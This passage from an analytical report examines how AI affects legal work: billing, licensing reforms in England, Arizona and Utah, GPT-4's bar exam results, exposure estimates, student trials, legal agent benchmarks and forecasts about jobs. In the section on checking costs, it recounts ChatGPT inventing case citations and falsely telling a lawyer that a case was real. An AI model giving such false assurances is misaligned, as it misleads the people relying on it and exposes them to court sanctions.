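Hourly billing can also weaken a law firm's incentive to save time. If a memo takes ten hours at $400 an hour, the client pays $4,000. If software cuts the work to six hours, the firm earns $2,400, unless it finds other work for the lawyer or raises the rate to $667. Under a fixed fee of $4,000, the firm would keep the whole saving. In 2025, 58% of the legal departments surveyed by the Association of Corporate Counsel paid standard hourly rates for litigation, and 16% used fixed fees.

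Firms lose less by working faster than this arithmetic implies if clients accept higher rates. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest American firms' revenue grew 13% in 2025 while their hours hardly changed. Hourly billing removes much of the incentive to work faster, but it has not stopped those firms from profiting. Some firms are changing anyway. Legal Futures published a commentary on Baker McKenzie, one of the world's largest law firms, moving away from hourly billing as its default.

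### Places that loosened the rules

England has long been the best test of whether licensing rules held back robot lawyers, because it has no general ban on unlicensed legal advice. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities for authorized people, including conducting a lawsuit and preparing certain property documents. Anyone, including a software company, may sell other legal advice. The same act let nonlawyers own law firms from 2011. Newspapers nicknamed the reform "Tesco law" because they expected supermarkets to sell legal services. The Co-operative Group did, but Tesco never opened a law firm. By the early 2020s, roughly one English law firm in ten had a license for nonlawyer ownership. Hourly billing continued, and many of the newly licensed firms were ordinary firms that had made a manager or a spouse a co-owner.

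Arizona ended its ban on nonlawyer ownership of law firms in 2021 and began licensing firms with nonlawyer owners, which it calls alternative business structures. It had approved more than a hundred by 2025, including one owned by the accounting firm KPMG. Much of the outside money has gone into firms that represent accident victims and into large group lawsuits, where advertising for clients is expensive. Nonlawyer owners still need licensed people to do the legal work, so the reform made it easier to finance software but did not let software practice law.

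Utah went further in 2020, when its supreme court opened a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which companies could apply for exemptions from both the ownership and the licensing rules. Participants had to report data on their customers, and the regulator looked for people who received bad advice, failed to use their rights or paid for services they didn't need. Complaints were rare, but few companies tried to sell software that gave legal advice without a lawyer. After the court narrowed the trial to services that reach people with little access to lawyers, the number of participants fell from about 40 in 2022 to about a dozen in 2025.

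Garfield, a law firm approved in England in 2025, came closest to being a licensed robot lawyer. It uses a language model to help small businesses collect unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The software writes to the debtor, for as little as £2 a letter, and prepares the court papers if the debtor doesn't pay. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which licenses English law firms, required the client's approval for each step and barred the software from suggesting case law, where language models make the most dangerous mistakes. Human solicitors remain responsible, and the firm must carry insurance. Firms built around AI have since entered conveyancing, the legal work of buying and selling homes.

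England did not have to change its law to approve Garfield. The framework had been in place for more than a decade, but no software had been good enough to build a firm on. This suggests that licensing and ownership rules explain little of why the forecasts of 2011 to 2021 failed, because the technology was too weak to test those rules. The rules probably matter more now, but Americans have got around them by asking general chatbots for help and representing themselves in court. Zhang and colleagues calculate that in fiscal 2025, 16.8% of federal civil cases not brought by prisoners involved someone without a lawyer, after nearly two decades in which the share stayed between 9.5% and 12.1%. The share rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' cases in the same districts. The timing is consistent with chatbots causing the rise but does not prove it.

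### Protecting clients or lawyers' income

Supporters of the rules argue that clients can't judge legal advice when they buy it. A badly drafted will may do no harm until its author dies, and a tenant who misses a defense may never learn that she had one. A licensed lawyer owes duties to the client, usually carries insurance and can lose the license. DoNotPay's customers had none of these protections. The small number of complaints in Utah is only partly reassuring, since people who don't recognize bad advice don't complain about it.

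Critics reply that lawyers wrote these rules and benefit from them. Low-income Americans get little or no legal help with most of their serious civil problems, so banning a cheap program often leaves them with nothing. New York's rules were an obstacle even for Upsolve, a nonprofit that wanted to train volunteers to give free advice on answering debt lawsuits. The volunteers would have taken few if any paying clients from lawyers, so the rule looks excessive, but this also suggests that it has purposes other than protecting lawyers' income. Other states have moved to keep the new business models out. Since January 2026, California has restricted its lawyers from sharing fees with nonlawyer-owned firms in places like Arizona.

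The FTC's case against DoNotPay shows a third option, which is to let anyone sell legal software and punish false claims about it. This keeps cheap services on the market, and regulators don't have to decide what counts as practicing law. It is also slow, and the order reached DoNotPay's earliest affected subscribers about four years after they signed up.

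## The 2023 forecasts about generative AI, checked in 2026

The products that companies sold as robot lawyers before 2022 searched, filled in forms or followed a script. ChatGPT, which the AI company OpenAI released in November 2022, could write a whole legal document on request. In March 2023 alone, OpenAI announced that its newest model had passed the bar exam, two groups of researchers estimated how much language models could affect each occupation, and economists at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate 44% of legal tasks, a figure lawyers still quote.

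None of the three estimates gives a date, so they can't yet be proved wrong as forecasts of jobs. But they also make claims about what software can do, and by late 2026 there is good evidence on those claims. There is weaker evidence on how much lawyers use the software, and some early evidence on demand for legal work.

### The bar exam

Most US states license lawyers through the Uniform Bar Exam, which combines multiple-choice questions, essays and practical drafting. It is scored out of 400, and most states set the pass mark between 260 and 270. OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-4, scored 298, and placed that score in the top 10% of test takers. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had scored 213, near the bottom.

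People who follow AI closely had expected a language model to pass the bar exam, but not so soon. In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI scores on several standard tests, one of which covers 57 subjects and includes bar-style law questions. The forecasters expected the best score on that test to reach about 57% by mid-2022, but it reached about 68%. In the last days of 2022 Michael Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz, who study law and computing, gave GPT-3.5 the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. It got about half the questions right, where guessing would get a quarter, and they forecast that a language model would pass that part "in the near future". GPT-4, which could pass it, had already finished training in August 2022.

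Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, discredited the top-10% claim. He showed that it seemed to be based on a comparison with people who took the exam in Illinois in February, many of whom had failed the previous July. He recalculated the ranking against other groups.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers in Illinois | About 90th percentile | – |
| July test takers in Illinois | Below 69th | About 48th |
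| First-time test takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the essay marks, because the graders had not followed the official procedure. GPT-4 still passed comfortably. The last row, which compares GPT-4 with people who passed, matters most for a forecast about lawyers, since all practicing lawyers have passed. GPT-4 scored lower on writing than about 85% of that group. The exam also gives candidates the facts, which a lawyer would have to find.

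### How the exposure scores were built

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, started from O*NET's 19,265 task descriptions. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. For each task, or for the broader activity behind it, raters judged whether a language model could cut the time a person needs by at least half without lowering the quality. They chose among three labels: not exposed, exposed directly through something like ChatGPT, or exposed only if someone built extra software around the model. Eloundou and colleagues then turned the labels into three scores for each occupation:

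- *low score = share of tasks directly exposed*
- *middle score = low score + half the share exposed only with extra software*
- *high score = low score + the whole share exposed only with extra software*

If an occupation had ten equally important tasks, with two directly exposed, five exposed only with extra software and three not exposed, its scores would be 20%, 45% and 70%. The three scores describe the same job and technology, but they count the five software-dependent tasks at zero, half and full weight. The differences between them reflect guesses about software that did not exist yet.

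GPT-4 produced one set of ratings, and people who had reviewed OpenAI's models produced another. GPT-4 gave legal secretaries and 85 other occupations a score of 100%, while the human raters gave that score to only 15 occupations. The two sets agreed on direct exposure for about 81% of tasks, but each marked only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, so two raters labeling at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their raters came from few occupations and mostly did not know the occupations they were rating. They also wrote that if jobs do not really break down into tasks, the analysis would be largely invalid.

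Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, scored abilities instead of tasks. O*NET rates how important each of 52 human abilities, such as written comprehension, is to each occupation. Survey respondents had rated how closely each ability relates to ten uses of AI, and for this version the researchers counted only language modeling:

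*occupation's score = average of (each ability's link to language modeling), weighted by how much the occupation uses that ability*

Legal services came first among industries in Felten and colleagues' 2023 ranking of exposure to AI language models. Arbitrators ranked 16th and judges 17th among occupations, though Frey and Osborne had given arbitrators only a 6% probability of automation ten years earlier. Lawyers did not make the top 20. The scores only rank occupations, so they don't show what share of the work AI could do, and Felten and colleagues took no position on whether AI would replace people or help them. ChatGPT had very little effect on the ranking, which had a correlation of 0.979 with the scores they published in 2021 for all ten uses of AI.

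Goldman's estimate came from Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023), in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They classed 13 of O*NET's 39 general work activities as open to automation by AI, including getting information, documenting it and judging whether something complies with a standard. O*NET also rates how difficult each activity is in a given occupation, from 1 to 7, and they assumed that AI could manage up to 4. Interpreting how foreign tax laws apply to American exports is a 4, and ruling on a complicated motion in court is a 6. They then weighted each activity by its importance and complexity to estimate the share of an occupation's work that AI could do. The average was 25% for all US work, 44% for legal occupations and 46% for office support, the group that includes legal secretaries.

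Goldman chose the cutoff of 4 by judgment, and the result depends on it. In the bank's other scenarios, the national share ranged from 14% to 27% depending on the assumed difficulty, but Goldman published no legal figure for them. Hatzius and colleagues assumed that the gains would come over ten years, starting when about half of businesses had adopted generative AI, and they called the starting date hard to predict. The electric motor and the personal computer had reached that level of adoption about twenty years after they were invented.

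### From 44% of tasks to 44% of jobs

Journalists changed the meaning of the 44% figure within days, much as they had with Deloitte's 39%. 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *44% of Investment Bankers Think They Can Make Lots of Money* (2023) collected examples of the coverage. Law.com correctly reported the estimate as the share of legal tasks that AI could automate, but the Observer reported that AI could replace 44% of legal positions. Law360's *AI Puts Nearly Half Of Legal Jobs At Risk* also turned tasks into jobs. The blog's writer had become suspicious after hearing vendors repeat the number to frighten lawyers into buying their products.

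Goldman's own wording contributed to this. It labeled its chart of the 44% as a share of "employment exposed to automation", and it headed another with the words "Replacement in Legal and Administrative Fields". The second chart used a rule the economists adopted only for illustration, under which AI would probably replace a job if it could do at least half the work and would help the worker if it could do between 10% and 49%. By this rule AI would replace 7% of American workers and help 63%. The rule would count a paralegal whose work is 49% exposed as helped and a colleague at 50% as replaced, though no employer would treat them so differently.

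### Law students with and without AI

Randomized trials test the time savings directly. In 2023 the law professors Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz had 60 University of Minnesota law students write a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a client memo. They randomly assigned access to GPT-4, and the graders did not know who had used it. GPT-4 improved quality only slightly and inconsistently, and the weakest students gained most. It reduced the time spent on every task, by amounts ranging from about 12% on the memo to about 32% on the contract.

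This result fits poorly with the exposure scores. Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed only if a model could at least halve the time it took, and the best software of 2023 did not come close to that on any task in the trial. The students were new to the tool and inexperienced in law, so practiced users might have saved more, but a chatbot should have been best at drafting tasks like these.

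Later software came much closer. Schwarcz and colleagues ran a second trial, published in 2025, with 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan and six tasks. Some used o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. Others used Vincent AI, a legal research product that retrieves real sources and answers from them, and a third group used no AI. This time both tools improved the quality of the work. Productivity, roughly the quality a student achieved per minute, rose on five of the six tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview. A 100% gain means the same quality in half the time, so only the best results reached the 2023 threshold for exposure.

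The students with o1-preview also handed in some invented material. Those with Vincent AI made about as many such errors as the students who worked without AI. Both trials used short assignments that the researchers wrote, with no client or opponent. They are good evidence that a person drafts faster with AI, but little evidence of how a whole law firm's hours would change.

### Whole assignments

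AI agents, programs that work through many steps on their own, now attempt longer legal jobs. Most evaluators use a test published by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. According to *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), the agent receives an instruction and a client's file for each task and must produce a finished piece of work, such as a report on which contracts in a planned acquisition restrict a change of owner. Experts list what a good answer must contain, and other AI models grade the result against each item. An agent completes a task only if it meets every item on the list.

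Several groups have run versions of this test with different tasks, graders and supporting software, and some changed the rules between versions, so their results do not form a single series.

| Who ran it, 2026 | Tasks that the best system fully completed | Criteria that it met |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey, May | 7.1% | Not given |
| Geng and Liu, June (without their own software) | 11.8% | About 83% |
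| Artificial Analysis, July | 14.2% | 93.6% |
| Artificial Analysis, second version | 20.8% | 94.4% |
| Vals AI, November | 27.1% | 96.3% |

The May figure comes from Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*. Geng and Liu (2026), in *Parthenon Law*, used the public set of 1,251 tasks, with a median of 57 criteria per task. Their row is for the best model without Parthenon, the software they built to guide models through legal work. With Parthenon, the best model met 90.2% of the criteria. Artificial Analysis, in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), and Vals AI, in *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), each ran the models on 120 private tasks.

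The two columns look contradictory, but the arithmetic reconciles them. A system that meets 96.3% of 57 criteria misses about two on an average task, and two misses are enough to fail. If the misses fell at random, the best system would complete only about 12% of its tasks:

*0.963 multiplied by itself 57 times ≈ 0.12*

The system completed 27% of its tasks, so the misses must cluster in the harder ones. By the same formula, a system that met 98.8% of criteria would complete half of its tasks. The completion rate could therefore jump soon without a dramatic change in the models.

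A partner would hardly call a draft useless for missing two of 57 points, and might well be pleased with it if it came from a junior associate. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis report no scores for human lawyers on these tasks, so we don't know how often an associate would pass. The strict rule is still relevant to jobs, because a firm can send out work unread only if nothing is missing.

Cost is unlikely to limit use of the software for long. In Harvey's May test, the leading model cost about $50 a task. In Vals AI's November test, a model called Muse Ember completed 25% of tasks at 12 cents each. The tests differ, but differences in method can't account for a cost gap of more than four hundredfold.

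Goldman's 44% was therefore probably too high for the software of 2023, which saved the students at most a third of their time. It is probably too low for the software of late 2026, when agents do respectable work on assignments well above the difficulty limit the economists assumed. As an estimate of technical potential, it was reasonable.

### How many lawyers use it

Surveys show AI use rising quickly but differ widely on how common it is. Clio, which sells software to law firms, reported in 2024 that 79% of legal professionals used AI in some way, up from 19% a year earlier. The American Bar Association's survey for the same year found 30%, up from 11%. In 2025 Thomson Reuters, which also sells legal AI, found 26% of legal organizations actively using generative AI, up from 14%. Much of the difference comes from what the surveys asked, since using "AI in some way" includes using a summary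 feature that came with other software.

Routine use was much rarer. In the same Thomson Reuters survey, which also covered tax, accounting and government staff, 13% of respondents called generative AI central to their organization's work, while 95% expected it to be within five years. A 2025 survey by the payments company AffiniPay found that 31% of legal professionals personally used generative AI at work but only 21% of firms had adopted it, so some lawyers were using tools their firms had not provided. The 52% of corporate legal departments that reported using AI that spring were also asked about any use, not specifically routine use.

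In the newest comparison of large firms, the careers publisher Chambers Associate surveyed associates from August 2025 to January 2026 and sorted 64 firms into four tiers by how well they had integrated AI. Zhang and colleagues matched 41 of these firms to financial records and found that the top tier earned $1.30 million per lawyer and the bottom tier $1.61 million. The richer firms were slower to integrate AI, perhaps because their clients care less about price. None of these surveys measures the share of working hours that involves AI. Most also predate the AI agents of late 2026, so current use is probably higher.

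### The cost of checking

Eloundou and colleagues foresaw the main obstacle in law, writing that the models' usefulness would depend on whether lawyers could trust the output without checking the original documents. Lawyers still can't do that in most work that matters. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the second version of the firm's test, also counted material hallucinations, meaning invented or false statements that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The best system, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, averaged 0.03 per task. Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 1.68, even though it met more of the criteria (96.0% against 94.4%). A draft can therefore cover nearly everything a partner asked for and still contain one or two false statements.

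Even at the better rate of 0.03 per task, a firm that sent out a thousand unread documents would send out about thirty serious falsehoods without knowing where they were. Someone has to read every document, or the firm has to accept the risk.

Courts have penalized lawyers for filing briefs with false citations generated by AI. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. In May 2025 a court official in California ordered two firms, including the global firm K&L Gates, to pay about $31,000 over a brief in which roughly nine of 27 citations were wrong. He wrote that the citations had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, until he tried to look them up. That July a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers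 from a case, reasoning that fines were not stopping the practice. By the end of 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, had logged several hundred such decisions worldwide, many of them involving people without lawyers.

The fines are small next to what AI can save, and lawyers lose more through the time they spend checking its work. A lawyer can find out in a minute whether a case exists, but to find out whether it supports the sentence citing it, she has to read the case, which is much of what she would have done without AI. If a memo takes ten hours by hand, and with AI she spends four hours on the sources and two on corrections, she saves four hours, or 40%. That is a large gain, but not enough to meet the 2023 definition of exposure.

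### Self-representation and legal spending

If AI does much of a lawyer's work, people might hire fewer lawyers. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this in US data up to 2025. They work for micro1, an AI data company that publishes three of the legal benchmarks they cite. They disclose this, and their figures on courts, spending and law firms do not depend on those benchmarks.

Their clearest finding is the jump in self-representation in federal civil cases not brought by prisoners, from an average of 10.7% between 2005 and 2022 to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. To separate the effect of chatbots from changes in the courts, Zhang and colleagues used prisoners' cases as a comparison group. Prisoners rarely have access to chatbots, but they file in the same courthouses under the same clerks and judges. For each of 89 districts, the calculation is roughly:

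*effect = (change in the non-prisoner share since 2022) − (change in the prisoner share since 2022)*

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that influenced both groups in a district equally. The estimated effect was 0.3 percentage points in fiscal 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025. The gap was already rising before ChatGPT, and adjusting for that trend lowers the 2025 estimate to 5.7.

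The differences between types of case fit this explanation. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 26% to 38% in civil rights suits, where someone has to write a complaint from scratch, but barely changed in patent and other intellectual property cases. Filings did not rise in California's small-claims courts, which use a one-page form.

Nearly all of the effect appears in 2025, so anything else that led more people outside prison to sue without a lawyer that year would produce the same pattern. About nine in ten prisoners' cases already involved someone without a lawyer, so that share had little room to rise along with the share for other people. The result holds in odds as well as percentages, which partly addresses this problem. The study does not cover state courts, where most American lawsuits are filed.

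Lawyers do not seem to have lost these cases. Between fiscal 2022 and 2025, non-prisoner cases involving someone without a lawyer rose from 22,234 to 41,377, while cases with lawyers on every side rose from 169,308 to 205,232. Many of the new plaintiffs would probably not have sued otherwise. Some of their suits may even create work for lawyers, since a company has to hire one to defend itself in federal court. The plaintiffs may gain less, because other researchers have found that judges dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often.

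Household spending on legal services, adjusted for inflation, was 12.1% above its 2010–2019 trend in 2025. It was already 8.9% above that trend in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect, so AI accounts for at most a small part of the gap.

Revenue at the 100 largest law firms grew 13% in 2025, mostly because rates rose about 9%. Hours rose 0.1% at the 50 of those firms in a Thomson Reuters sample, though the revenue figure covers all 100 and also includes fixed fees and foreign offices. Hours at midsize firms, which charge much less, grew about 5% in the second half of the year. Clients may be sending routine work to cheaper firms and leaving the expensive ones with work where price is least important, which would let the largest firms charge more even as they lose work. Zhang and colleagues, who suggest this explanation, do not claim that AI caused the shift, because companies were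 moving work this way long before 2022.

Companies could also use AI to bring the work in-house, but they had not hired noticeably more lawyers for it by 2024. Of lawyers employed in the private sector, 28.7% worked outside law firms in 2019 and 29.0% in 2024. Most of the earlier growth in that share came between 2013 and 2016.

Anyone who tests exposure scores against employment risks mistaking an earlier decline for an effect of AI. Among eight kinds of legal work, those on which AI scored best in 2026, such as patents and tax, tended to be those in which large firms' hours had fallen. But the scores correlated more strongly with hours in 2022 (−0.65) than with the change in hours from 2022 to 2025 (−0.36), and patent and tax work had already shrunk before lawyers could have used ChatGPT for it.

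## Forecasts of 2025 and 2026 that are not yet due

The exposure estimates of 2023 had no firm dates. Several later forecasts do have them, and the earliest fall due in 2027. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but the criteria for judging each one right or wrong can be written down now, before anyone knows which interpretation will favor the forecaster.

### Amodei's half of entry-level jobs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most quoted of these forecasts in May 2025. He told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported the forecast and listed law among the professions at risk. The figures are the reporters' paraphrase, but Amodei repeated the jobs figure in his own words in January 2026.

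The five years end in May 2030. The unemployment forecast is easy to check. The US rate was 4.2% in June 2026 and would have to reach 10%. The forecast for entry-level white-collar jobs is harder to check because no official series counts them, but there is a reasonable substitute for new lawyers. Every spring the American Bar Association collects figures on how many of the previous year's law graduates have full-time, long-term jobs that require a law license. The count for the class of 2029 should come out around May 2030. If it is half the count for the class of 2024, and law schools are still producing about as many graduates, Amodei will have been right about new lawyers.

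Amodei left himself some room by using "could" rather than "will". In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote in one place that AI could "displace" half of these jobs and in another that they would be "disrupted", and a disrupted job may still exist.

The essay also explains why Amodei expects AI to differ from earlier machines. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar general abilities, so a graduate who can't find work in one field would normally try another, but AI would affect all three at once. People also tend to keep the parts of a job that a machine does badly, and he expects AI companies to find those gaps and train their models to fill them. He allowed up to five years because companies are slow to adopt technology, and he agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

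In May 2026 Amodei seemed to soften his position. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he invoked the Jevons paradox, in which demand responds so strongly that making something cheaper to use increases the total amount used. If AI does 90% of a job, he said, people spend all their time on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive.

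This was less of a retreat than it looked. The January essay contains the same arithmetic in a passage on farm machinery, where it describes a middle stage that lasts until machines do nearly everything. Amodei wrote that he would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the whole history of farming, in which displaced workers found other jobs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote of a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss, this time without a number or a date. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work*, from the same month, expects some displacement, "though we cannot say how much". None of these texts withdraws the 2025 forecast, so it seems fair to keep scoring it.

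In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, made a forecast that sounds like the opposite of Amodei's. McCrory wrote that he did not think AI would noticeably raise unemployment over the following twelve months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). Both men could be right, because McCrory's forecast falls due in July 2027 and Amodei's runs almost three years longer.

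### Suleyman's 12 to 18 months

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, set a much closer date. In a February 2026 interview with the Financial Times, he predicted "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people, and said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, as The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him. Futurism quotes the same words and places the interview on a Wednesday, which was February 11, so the forecast falls due between February and August 2027.

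Suleyman made two claims, and one could easily prove more accurate than the other. Human-level performance is a claim about technical potential. In November 2026 the best system fully completed 27% of the legal assignments in Vals AI's test, and that share could pass half by August 2027, given how quickly scores rose during 2026. Read literally, "will be fully automated" is a claim about adoption, that law offices will hand most of their computer work over to software entirely. Lawyers would have to stop checking the output within nine months, which is very unlikely.

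Fortune (2026) summarized Suleyman's forecast as 18 months until law school and business school graduates "are out of luck", but his quoted words were about tasks.

### The AI Futures Project's 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. On November 10, 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

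Their main evidence came from METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this amounted to a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance by November.

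Their record gives some reason for caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Their scenario had been too fast for most of a year, but the newest data then put the speedup five months ahead of it.

No single result can refute a 35–65% chance. If such AI does not exist on January 1, 2028, that will be only weak evidence against the 35% estimate. The forecast also does not cover headcount. Even if such AI exists by the end of 2027, Amodei's forecast about jobs will have about 29 months left.

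### Other forecasts, and how to mark them all

Forecasts from within the legal business are milder and mostly undated. Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch company that sells software to law firms, argued in June 2026 that AI would raise clients' expectations without reducing demand for legal work. *The most reassuring argument about AI and jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company relied partly on internal findings that AI did professional-quality work on 50–60% of individual tasks but on only about 2% of whole projects. The 2% figure may not hold for long, since Vals AI's 27%, though from a different test, also measures whole assignments.

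Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist known for doubting large gains from AI, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI would likely displace 10% of jobs within a decade. His forecast covers all jobs, and an occupation better suited to automation could lose a far larger share.

| Forecast | Due date | What would make it right |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025: AI could end half of entry-level white-collar jobs | May 2030 | For new lawyers, half as many of the class of 2029 as of the class of 2024 find lasting legal jobs |
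| Amodei, May 2025: unemployment could reach 10–20% | May 2030 | The US rate reaches 10%, with AI as a main cause |
| Suleyman, February 2026: AI will fully automate most of lawyers' computer tasks | August 2027 | Law offices leave more than half of these tasks to software, without correction |
| McCrory, July 2026: AI will not noticeably raise unemployment | July 2027 | The US rate stays near 4.2%, or rises for other reasons |
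| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026: AI can probably replace the best AI researchers | End of 2027 | An AI company would sooner lose all its human researchers than its AI |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026: 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work | End of 2027 | One result cannot settle it |
| Acemoglu, July 2026: 10% job displacement is likely | July 2036 | One job in ten goes because of AI, by an agreed estimate |
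| Wolters Kluwer, June 2026: AI will raise expectations, not cut demand | None given | Too vague to mark |

The Law Society's forecast of about 308,000 British legal jobs also falls due in 2027.

### Why hiring falls before headcount

Because a firm can shrink by leaving vacancies unfilled, a small fall in the number of people it needs causes a large fall in hiring:

*vacancies = people who leave + change in the number of people needed*

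Suppose a firm has 100 paralegals, 12 of whom leave each year, so it normally advertises 12 jobs. If new software lets it manage with 97, it advertises only nine. Headcount falls by 3% and vacancies by 25%. This mostly affects beginners, since they would have applied for those jobs.

Vacancies magnify the effect of every other cause in the same way. If the software has no effect, but a weak job market persuades three of the twelve leavers to stay, the firm also advertises nine jobs, and it still employs 100 people. High interest rates reduce house sales and company takeovers, and therefore the legal work on both. A firm that hired too many people in a boom may advertise hardly any jobs for the next two years. A fall in vacancies can therefore give early warning of a fall in headcount, but often headcount doesn't fall afterwards.

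### Graduates, staff cuts and new jobs

About 93% of American law graduates in the class of 2024 had jobs ten months after graduating, the highest rate that the National Association for Law Placement had recorded. The largest firms then hired fewer of the class of 2025, which looks like the first sign of the decline that Amodei forecast.

The timing makes that doubtful. Large American firms choose most of their new lawyers through summer jobs, which they fill about a year ahead. They therefore picked most of their 2025 starters in 2023, when GPT-4 was a few months old and the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 had just ended. On the same schedule, most students recruited in 2026 will start work in 2028, so until then class sizes will reflect little of any effect from the AI agents of 2026.

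Announced job cuts have fallen on support staff. Clifford Chance, one of London's largest firms, said in late 2025 that it would cut about a tenth of its London business services staff, around 50 people. It cited AI, weaker demand for some services and a shift of work to Poland and India. In February 2026 Baker McKenzie announced a plan to cut support jobs worldwide, reportedly between 600 and 1,000, and gave its use of AI as one reason. Outsiders can't tell how much of either cut was due to AI, and a firm may prefer to credit AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

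AI has also created legal jobs, though few so far. The best known is the legal engineer, who turns lawyers' work into instructions and procedures that AI systems can follow. According to *The rise of the legal engineer* (Krajelis, 2026), 46 lawyers left the 200 highest-earning American firms for AI companies in the first half of 2026, and 15 of them became legal engineers. Law firms compete for the same people, usually under titles that mention innovation, so the total number of these jobs is larger. It is still small next to the country's more than 800,000 lawyers. These jobs also do not obviously replace entry-level ones. Jana Elmore, whom Krajelis interviewed, had ten years' experience when she left a large firm for the AI company Legora.

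### The 61% fall in British paralegal vacancies

In June 2026 The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reported that British paralegal vacancies had fallen by more than 60% since 2023. The figure comes from GenieAI, a legal technology company, which found 61% fewer listings on the job board Adzuna than in August 2023. Over the latest year, listings fell about 21% on each of Adzuna, Reed and LinkedIn. GenieAI, which sells AI products, attributed the decline to AI.

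The one-year figure is given alongside a 7.1% fall in all British vacancies, but the 61% has no such comparison, even though nearly every kind of job advertisement became scarcer over that longer period. Workplace Journal's *Job postings fall by over 40% since 2023 following NIC rise* reports that postings of all kinds on another job board, Jooble, fell by more than 40% between early 2023 and early 2025. Jooble's count also jumped by 225% in August 2023, the month from which GenieAI measures. Adzuna's count may not have jumped then, but a single month on a job board is a poor starting point.

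Together, the two GenieAI figures show that most of the fall in paralegal listings came before mid-2025. For every 100 listings in August 2023, there were about 49 in mid-2025 and 39 in mid-2026. Listings fell by about 32% a year over the first 22 months, when few lawyers used AI routinely and the software was much weaker, and by 21% over the latest year. The decline slowed as the software improved, which would be surprising if AI were the main cause.

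Listings for legal secretaries show the reverse pattern. They were down 41% since 2023 and 37% over the latest year, so almost the whole fall was recent. That timing fits AI better as a cause, and it fits the support-staff cuts at large firms, although one year of listings is weak evidence.

Other British sources also point to ordinary causes. City AM's *Legal sector job vacancies in the City plummeted last year* reported that vacancies at City of London law firms were already dropping in 2023 as firms returned to pre-pandemic hiring levels. Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Already Showing Signs of Slashing UK Job Openings* (2025) attributed the national decline to slow growth and high borrowing rates. It also covered a McKinsey analysis, *Not yet productive, already disruptive*, that found a gap linked to AI. Between spring 2022 and spring 2025, online job advertisements fell by 38% in highly exposed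 occupations, with legal work among the larger declines, and by 21% in the least exposed. If the 21% is what would have happened without AI, more than half of the fall in exposed occupations had other causes.

The number of practicing solicitors in England and Wales reached a record 176,440 in April 2026, up 3.1% in a year. This growth is weaker evidence against an AI effect than it seems, because new solicitors usually started training at least two years before qualifying.

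### Young workers in other exposed occupations

Economists disagree about young workers in much the same way. In 2025 researchers at Stanford reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed American occupations had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed workers. Retellings, including Lichtenberg's, often misreport this relative decline as a 13% drop in employment.

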